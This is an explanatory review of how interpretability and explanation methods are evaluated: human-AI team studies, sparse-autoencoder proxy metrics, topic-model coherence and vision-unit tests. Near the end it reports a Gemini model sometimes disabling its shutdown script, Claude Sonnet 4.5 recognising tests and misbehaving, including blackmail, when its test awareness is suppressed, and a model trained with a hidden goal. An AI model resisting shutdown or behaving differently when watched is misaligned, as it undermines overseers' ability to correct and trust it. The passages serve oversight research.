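In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 researchers and practitioners wanted their explanations to increase trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, and 15 of the 34 said they had struggled to check whether an explanation was any good.

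Error detection is the most useful of these outcomes for oversight, but it isn't a direct measure of understanding either. A doctor who makes every diagnosis without using the model will catch many of its errors without learning how it works. A study should therefore also report how often people accept the model's correct advice.

### Why joint accuracy misleads

Decision accuracy seems the most practical outcome, but it mixes the model's skill with the person's judgment. Let m be the model's accuracy, a the share of right advice that people accept, and c the share of wrong advice that they correct. In a two-class task, anyone who rejects wrong advice gives the right answer, so

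team accuracy = m·a + (1 − m)·c.

Here are three invented cases:

| Case | Model accuracy (m) | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong advice corrected (c) | Team accuracy | Errors caught in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 6 of 20 |
| More accurate model | 90% | 90% | 30% | 84% | 3 of 10 |
| Original model with an explanation | 80% | 95% | 20% | 80% | 4 of 20 |

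The more accurate model raises the team's accuracy by six points, although people treat its advice exactly as before. With the explanation, people catch fewer errors, but the team's accuracy still rises by two points because they are more willing to accept any advice, and most of the advice is right.

The effect of an explanation on the team is

m × (change in a) + (1 − m) × (change in c),

which here is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. With a model that is right 80% of the time, a point of acceptance counts four times as much as a point of correction. If the researchers had chosen test cases so that half of the advice was wrong, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered the team's accuracy by 2.5 points.

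The team with the explanation also does no better than the model alone, so people could score the same 80% by accepting every recommendation without reading anything.

### Do explanations help teams beat both members?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that several earlier studies had concluded that explanations improve people's decisions, even though the AI alone would have done better than the human-AI team. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the team 74.6% and the AI 87.0%. When the AI is so much more accurate than people, an explanation can improve the team's score just by persuading people to defer to the AI.

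Bansal and colleagues therefore selected items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and on 13 of the 20 logic questions. Participants could earn a bonus by scoring above 90% on the reviews, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

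On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. These explanations added nothing to the accuracy people reached with the recommendation and confidence, but someone who compared the last group only with people working alone would credit them with a gain of six points. Explanations brought no significant gain over confidence on the other two tasks either.

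The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by five points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so people learned to be wary. With only eight wrong recommendations in each set of reviews, a few unusual reviews could also explain the difference.

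The study also tested explanations written by an expert. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants rated these useful, compared with 38% for the AI's own explanations in the same format. The expert's explanations didn't significantly improve participants' decisions.

### Evidence from many experiments

Bansal and colleagues' human-AI teams did better than either member alone, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two members working alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

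Who was better at the task mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the same design and the same AI accuracy led to opposite results:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the human-AI team's success with birds reflects people's knowledge of birds more than their understanding of the AI.

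The same researchers have since automated this work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35.

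This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone (p = 0.002). This is compatible with Bansal and colleagues' finding, because explanations that persuade people to defer to an AI that is better than they are would also produce a gain over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a second AI system check more, but they say larger independent audits are needed.

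### Trusting the less useful explanation

Researchers can ask people which explanation they trust instead of measuring their decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the answers are a good guide in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. A simulated AI classified photos of meals by whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time, and its explanations were either four photos of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

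In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer, as in a simulatability test. In the other, people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: people who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Judging meals: people who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
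| Judging meals: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging meals: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the meals trusted the ingredient lists more, but they were much better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw similar meals. The prediction task did not show this advantage, and joint accuracy would barely have shown it. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the last two rows give a joint accuracy of about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference overall.

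They think the two tasks differ in how much attention people pay. Nobody can predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip it and follow the recommendation. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them study the explanations. The group was small and mostly graduate students, so this result is only suggestive. The evidence from the two main experiments is stronger, since Buçinca and colleagues ran both again and got the same main results.

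### Understanding a model and missing its mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it makes a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

The models were simple weighted sums. One used two features:

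price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

One model used two facts about each apartment, and the other used these and six more, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw a black box that displayed only the price. All participants could see all eight facts. The two models gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model rather than from its accuracy.

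In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The results differed across the three outcomes.

People were best at guessing the prices the model would predict when they saw the weights of the two-feature model, and worst when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model. Even people who saw a black box guessed better than those who saw the eight-feature weights.

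On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed the model's prices no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On average, their changes made the estimates worse, so they would have done better to follow the model. They still did better than a fifth group, which had no model.

The last apartment tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. It was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model valued it at $1,516,000, including $1,050,000 for the bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who saw a black box, even though they could work out from the weights why it was so high.

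Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then ran three more experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Catching mistakes when the weights were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to those elsewhere in the US | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
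| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning beside unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

For example, someone who first says $800,000, sees a model price of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same for the short visible formula and the eight-feature black box. It also did not differ significantly when the researchers attributed the black box's prices to a human expert instead of a model.

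The researchers considered two reasons why visible weights made people worse at catching mistakes. People who had just predicted the model's high price might have stuck too close to that number, or the weights might have distracted them from the odd number of bathrooms. The researchers left out the prediction step in the fourth experiment, and people who saw the weights still did worse unless they got the warning. This suggests that distraction was the cause, although the warning also included an instruction to take the odd layout into account, which may have pushed both groups towards similar prices.

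The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments by reading the formula and seeing how much it overvalued extra bathrooms. A readable model may therefore help someone looking for its weaknesses more than someone pricing one apartment after another. The experiments tested only laypeople and two similar models of apartment prices, so they can't show whether experts would be distracted in the same way.

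### Data scientists and their tools

Professionals who look for weaknesses in models don't always find them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in census data and trained models on it to predict who earned more than $50,000. They then gave 11 data scientists a tool for examining the models. Some used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each input, each of which people can plot and read. The others used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

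On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems. For one problem, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed it. One of the others looked at the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

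Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Every plot had an axis for the score the tool gave each input. For plots that explained a single prediction, 5.6% of respondents could accurately say what the score meant, compared with 1.9% for the other plots. People read the GAM's plots more accurately than SHAP's, although the two underlying models were almost equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

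About half of the respondents saw plots with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These plots made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds thought it was ready. One respondent, who had seen the normal SHAP plots, wrote that the performance numbers "seem good" and that they would deploy the model and see if it worked. People with more machine learning experience tended to read the plots more accurately and to be less willing to deploy.

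## Automatic scores and downstream tasks: the case of sparse autoencoders

A user study can cover a few dozen explanations, but a sparse autoencoder can split the activity of one layer of a language model into tens of thousands of candidate features. Researchers therefore rate autoencoders mostly with proxy metrics. This makes it easy to infer from a better proxy score that understanding has improved, without testing whether it has.

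### How a sparse autoencoder works

A layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and only a few concepts are active at once.

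A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list z, which holds the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the original list:

z = f(Wx + b),

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

The function f sets weak entries to zero, and training fits W, b, c and the directions d₁ to dₘ. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

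‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, which a larger λ makes stronger. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. In a typical experiment, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 73,728 features to represent Gemma-2-2B's activations, with about 160 active for each token.

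For example, suppose the activations are (4, 3) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly as 4 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. That feature may well be a concept the model uses, but the formula doesn't reward the autoencoder for finding such concepts.

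### Why scores came to stand for interpretability

Nobody has a list of the features a language model really uses, so an autoencoder's features can't be compared with them directly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that earlier work mostly relied on proxy metrics instead. Three of these metrics are especially common.

- **Explained variance** is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. A value of 0.85 means that the reconstruction misses 15% of the variation.
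- **Loss recovered** measures how well the language model still works when a program replaces its activations with the reconstruction. If the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations set to zero and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0), or 95%.
- **The automatic interpretability score** uses language models as labellers and judges. One reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, such as "mentions of rivers". A judge then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

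Each of these measures has a plausible link to understanding. If a few features can rebuild the activations, they may be the parts the model built them from. If the model still works with the reconstruction in place of the activations, the reconstruction has kept what the model needs. If a short description predicts when a feature is active, the feature seems to mean something. Early work such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) claimed interpretability in its title, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the automatic score as its measure of interpretability.

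But the first two scores don't involve a description that a person could read. The third is a kind of simulatability test in which a language model replaces the person and predicts the feature's activity, not the output of the model being studied. A feature that is active on every mention of a river would get a perfect score even if it had no effect on the rest of the model.

### Autoencoders for random networks

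In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the usual randomisation check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using both the trained models and several randomised versions. In a control, they replaced the numbers representing each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and a judge used the descriptions to tell correctly marked words from wrongly marked ones.

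The control scored close to chance, as it should. But in many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models.

This can happen because language is already sparse, meaning that any given word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros. If the layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a small random network with such steps seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even add to it. They leave open whether preserved or added sparsity explains the results for language models.

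They did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones, the entropy of a feature's activity across words. If p is the share of the activity that falls on a particular word, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 bits for a feature active only on "river" and 3 bits for one equally active on eight words. The entropy rose in later layers of trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones. The random networks' features therefore mostly responded to single words, which made them easy to describe and easy for a judge to predict. A high labelling score can't distinguish such a feature from a more abstract one that the network had to learn.

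The entropy results suggest that autoencoders do find something extra in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They also cite an experiment on chess games in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions to test whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its input well has found the right features. On the more realistic version of these data, where some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

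For real activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared fully trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. One had a decoder frozen at random directions, and another had a frozen random encoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table also includes a causal editing test, which checks whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing other facts about Paris.

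| Version | Explained variance | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also had an automatic interpretability score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match trained autoencoders, but this is mostly true of the soft-frozen one, which isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given target, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder was also trained. The fully frozen versions, which are closer to a placebo, left 40% or more of the variance unexplained, compared with 15% for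 full training.

Sparse probing is a hard score to defend even when trained autoencoders are compared with the fully frozen versions. In this test, a program picks the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how accurately that feature classifies new examples. In one comparison, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.70 and the one with a frozen random encoder scored 0.65, while guessing would score 0.50. About three quarters of the advantage over guessing therefore came without learning when features should be active. With tens of thousands of random features to choose from, some will match almost any concept fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

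### An audit of the benchmark suite

Chanin (2026), who helped create SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite, audited six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two failed badly.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data where every doctor is male. A program removes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation removes the N features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that the others can still be recognised. With N = 500, both scores got worse as the autoencoders trained longer.

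Chanin also used artificial data with known features, where an autoencoder's true quality can be measured. At the usual setting of N = 10, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. At N = 500, the metric's rank correlation with true quality was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 at N = 10, so it is useless as a guide to quality at that setting.

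Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on the tasks where it should track quality. But its scores can hit a ceiling. On one set of tasks, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though the average match between their features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The automatic interpretability score was one of two that Chanin couldn't check for accuracy, in its case because artificial data contain no text to describe.

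Differences between scores can also come from random noise. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. If the standard deviation is s, two single runs have to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable. For the automatic interpretability score, that is 0.016, so the gap of 0.02 between Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen and fully trained versions is close to the limit. Targeted probe perturbation with N = 50 averaged 0.094, and two runs would have to differ by 0.083, so a rise from 0.09 to 0.15 might be only noise.

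The problem is worst for the small improvements that most papers on autoencoders report. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starts each. On several scores, a different variant scored best for each start.

### Probing and steering against simple baselines

Because proxy metrics are uncertain, Kantamneni and colleagues argue for judging autoencoders on practical tasks that are hard to fake. They chose probing, with tasks such as predicting from a language model's activations whether a headline ran on the front page. They expected readable features to help when examples were scarce or badly labelled, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns.

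They used 113 datasets and five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. To avoid choosing the winner with hindsight, they picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and measured it on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Under normal conditions, they chose the autoencoder probe for 14 datasets, and including it slightly lowered the average test score. It also gave no overall benefit when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better on average with noisy labels and generally held up better when the test texts differed from the training texts.

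Among the autoencoder probes, the more accurate ones seemed harder to read. Probes were more accurate when they used more features and when the autoencoders were less sparse, but a person can read a probe that uses 16 features more easily than one that uses 128.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a concept. They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from the automatic labels of existing autoencoders. One of the baselines, difference in means, takes the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. To steer, a program adds a multiple of the result to the activations. A language model rated each steered text from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the user's instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score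 was

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

This is 0 if any rating is 0, so a text full of references to the concept scores nothing if it is gibberish.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
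| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

The two rows for autoencoders suggest that many of the automatic labels were poor. A feature chosen because its automatic label matched a concept detected that concept much less well than a feature chosen using labelled examples. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, because automatic labelling tends to describe single words and miss abstract ideas.

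The table also shows that a high detection score can come from the text rather than from how the model works. Counting words, which doesn't involve the language model's activations, did about as well as the best autoencoder feature. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was among the worst methods for steering. Someone who found a direction by probing and claimed that the model uses it to write about the concept would be making the kind of leap from association to cause that Joshi and colleagues counted.

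### A partial rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took better labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag whose posts it picked out best, dropped features with little apparent effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, although prompting still did better.

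The comparison with LoRA is uncertain because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA figure from Wu and colleagues' experiment, which used different concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only the best-matching features, so their result is little evidence about an average feature.

Their more convincing evidence is the rating for the concept alone. With the old labels, steering with features scored far below prompting on this rating, but the new labels closed most of the gap. Dropping the filter for effects on the output made little difference, so features that matched a topic in posts usually pushed the model towards that topic as well. This supports a causal claim about those features, which reconstruction error cannot do. It also shows that AxBench's low steering scores were partly due to the labels.

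### What autoencoders are still good for

The baselines that beat autoencoders require researchers to choose a concept in advance. A researcher can't compute a difference in means for "mentions of baseball" without first thinking of baseball and collecting examples. An autoencoder produces its list of features without either step, so researchers can use it to find concepts that nobody had thought to test.

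One team studying why language models make up facts found some features that were active for people and things the model could recall facts about, and others that were active for those it couldn't. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about unfamiliar things or refuse to answer simple questions. The team hadn't selected the features for any effect on refusal, which makes a lucky match less likely. The steering experiment is the evidence for what these features do, and it would be just as strong if the autoencoder had a mediocre reconstruction score.

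### The case for judging interpretability by results

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, makes a strong case for using performance as evidence. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how low they could push the reconstruction error at each level of sparsity. They later concluded that they had learned little from this, because nobody could say what a lower but still considerable error meant. They learned far more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that autoencoder probes would cope better with unfamiliar data, and the tests showed that this was mostly wrong.

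They therefore recommend that researchers choose a "proxy task" (a concrete task on today's models that tracks a larger goal) and try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its chain of thought, guessed that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown came first, and tested this by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so the team did not need to examine its internals.

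A researcher who claims to understand something should be able to predict or do something that others can't, and testing the claim on a task can show that it's wrong. But this argument differs from the shortcut because it treats success as evidence of understanding only if the insight produced the success and simpler methods can't match it.

Bayes' rule shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a reader gives a researcher's account of a model a 30% chance of being right. If it is right, the method built on it has an 80% chance of success. If it is wrong, the method still succeeds with probability q, for reasons unrelated to the account. After a success, the probability that the account is right is

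0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × q).

If simple methods that ignore the account also usually succeed, q might be 0.7, and the probability rises only from 30% to 33%. If they nearly always fail and a placebo version of the method fails too, q might be 0.1, and the probability rises to 77%. Until someone has run the baselines, an impressive result on the task may provide almost no evidence for the account.

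Google DeepMind describes a project that comes close to meeting the first condition. Researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The base model could continue sensibly from "Wait" but rarely wrote it at the right time. The researchers guessed that training had mainly taught the model when to use skills it already had. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

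The researchers used the hypothesis to design their hybrid, so the hybrid's success is some evidence for the hypothesis. A good placebo would be a hybrid that goes back just as often but at random moments. If it did as well, the timing wouldn't matter and the explanation would be wrong.

### Success without understanding

The team at Google DeepMind acknowledge that people can optimise a proxy task without making progress on the real goal. A lie detector that only detects lies when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every lie that a model plans more carefully. Even a task designed to test understanding can have this problem. In one exercise, researchers had to find a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. Their dataset included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of the successful solutions amounted to a text search. Those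 solutions don't show that the researchers could read the goal from the model itself.

Failure on a task can also mislead. Prompting is a very hard baseline for steering to beat because developers train models to follow prompts, so a feature could be a real part of the model's computation and still steer the model less well than a prompt does. An account of a model can also be correct long before anybody finds a use for it. Google DeepMind accepts that its approach might miss some breakthroughs from open-ended research, and wants part of the field to continue that research.

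The most serious objection is that success on a task may not show which causal claim is true. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for this awareness. When they subtracted the vector from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind presents this as a success for simple methods, since autoencoders did no better, and notes that the researchers understood very little of what happened inside the model.

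There are two possible explanations for the rise. The model may behave worse when it doesn't realise it is being tested, which would make the 8% a better estimate of its behaviour in real use. Or the vector may contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the extra misbehaviour. The team think the second explanation is unlikely but say that researchers must check for it. They report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone, so removing those remarks was not enough to change the behaviour.

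Subtracting the vector in situations where the model shows no sign of test awareness could separate the explanations. If subtraction removes only test awareness, the model's behaviour there should stay the same. If misbehaviour rises there too, subtraction has some other effect, and the 8% is partly a product of the method.

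## Do accuracy and interpretability rise together when both are measured?

Several teams have measured both accuracy and interpretability in the same models, and the relation between the two depends on what made one model more accurate than another. Some authors assume that a more accurate model is also easier to understand, while others treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that they must have gained interpretability. Both groups assume a fixed relation between two things that they could measure separately.

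### Topic models and the odd word out

A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents without anyone naming them in advance. Each theme, or topic, is a list of word probabilities, and the model treats each document as a mixture of topics. In a newspaper, one topic might give high probabilities to "film", "theater" and "director". People use topics to browse and summarise large collections, so the topics have to make sense to them. But researchers used to judge these models mainly by predictive likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the words in documents it wasn't trained on.

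Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, added two tests with people. In one, word intrusion, people see a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. They pick the word that doesn't belong, and a random guess has a one in six chance of being right. Most people can spot "apple" among five farm animals and pets. But when the model's five most probable words for a topic were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of eight people picked "taxis" instead of the intruder.

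In topic intrusion, people see the start of a document and four topics. Three are the document's main topics according to the model, and people try to pick the fourth. The score for each answer is

log(model's share for the real intruder / model's share for the topic chosen).

A correct answer scores 0. If the model assigned 1% of the document to the real intruder and 20% to the person's choice, the score is log(0.05), or about −3.

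The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The table shows the average log likelihood per word on Wikipedia, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Number of topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −7.53 | −7.53 | −7.54 |
| 100 | −7.46 | −7.44 | −7.47 |
| 150 | −7.43 | −7.39 | −7.44 |

The correlated topic model (CTM), which accounts for some topics tending to occur together, generally predicted new documents best but generally did worst on both tests with people. Across all the models, better likelihood was associated with slightly worse scores on those tests.

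The experiment shows that choosing the model with the best likelihood can mean choosing topics that people find less coherent, but it doesn't show that better prediction makes topics harder to understand. The differences in likelihood were small. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, CTM gave each word about 4% more probability than LDA on average. Models with more topics also tended to predict better, and their topics were narrower, which may explain part of the trend. Chang and colleagues also suggest that because CTM's topics are correlated, the intruder may come from a closely related topic and be hard to spot even if the topic makes sense.

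### An automatic score in place of people

Researchers then looked for a cheaper substitute for these tests and settled on coherence, which measures how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a reference collection. The usual score for two words a and b is

NPMI = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b).

Suppose two words each occur in 1% of short passages. If they occur together in 0.5% of passages, their score is log(50)/−log(0.005), or 0.74. If they occur together only as often as chance predicts, their score is 0. Early studies found that this score correlated with human judgments.

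Those studies used older topic models. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on newer models built with neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically tested this with people. Hoyle and colleagues then compared two neural models with LDA, using at least 15 people per topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on the automatic measure. People also did better at word intrusion with D-VAE, but they rated LDA's topics as more coherent.

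The correlation between automatic scores and human judgments ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the test and the reference collection. Even with the best automatic score, about a fifth of the significant differences were not matched by a difference in human judgments.

The score rewards obscure words, which is part of the problem. People said they knew the words in LDA's topics more than 90% of the time, compared with 70% for D-VAE. One high-scoring D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from company earnings reports, such as "6mo" and "otc", which often occur together but mean little to most people. The human tests have a related weakness, because their results depend on what people know about the source. Only 23% of people found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "taxes" and "broker", although the topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints property listings.

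More recently, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, asked ten philosophy students to judge topics that 18 models had produced from almost 17,000 articles on the philosophy of science. Across nearly 4,000 judgments, coherence and word intrusion still didn't always agree. In a new task, the students also decided whether eight words came from one topic or two. Their answers seemed to match an automatic measure of how little the topics overlap, so some automatic scores may be better substitutes for human judgment than others.

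*ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) made the test more like real use. A person reads documents from one topic, works out what they have in common and decides which other documents belong with them. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator on this task. Researchers who use such a model as a judge can therefore cite a direct comparison with people, which the 40 papers on neural topic models could not do for their own scores.

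### Nine vision models

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether a decade of progress in image recognition had made networks easier to understand. They compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

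They tested individual units, which are small parts of a network that respond to patterns in an image. For each unit, people saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The examples were either real photos or synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. People then saw two new photos and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This is a simulation test for one part of a network instead of its final output.

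The researchers tested 767 randomly chosen units from different layers, with 30 people for each. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

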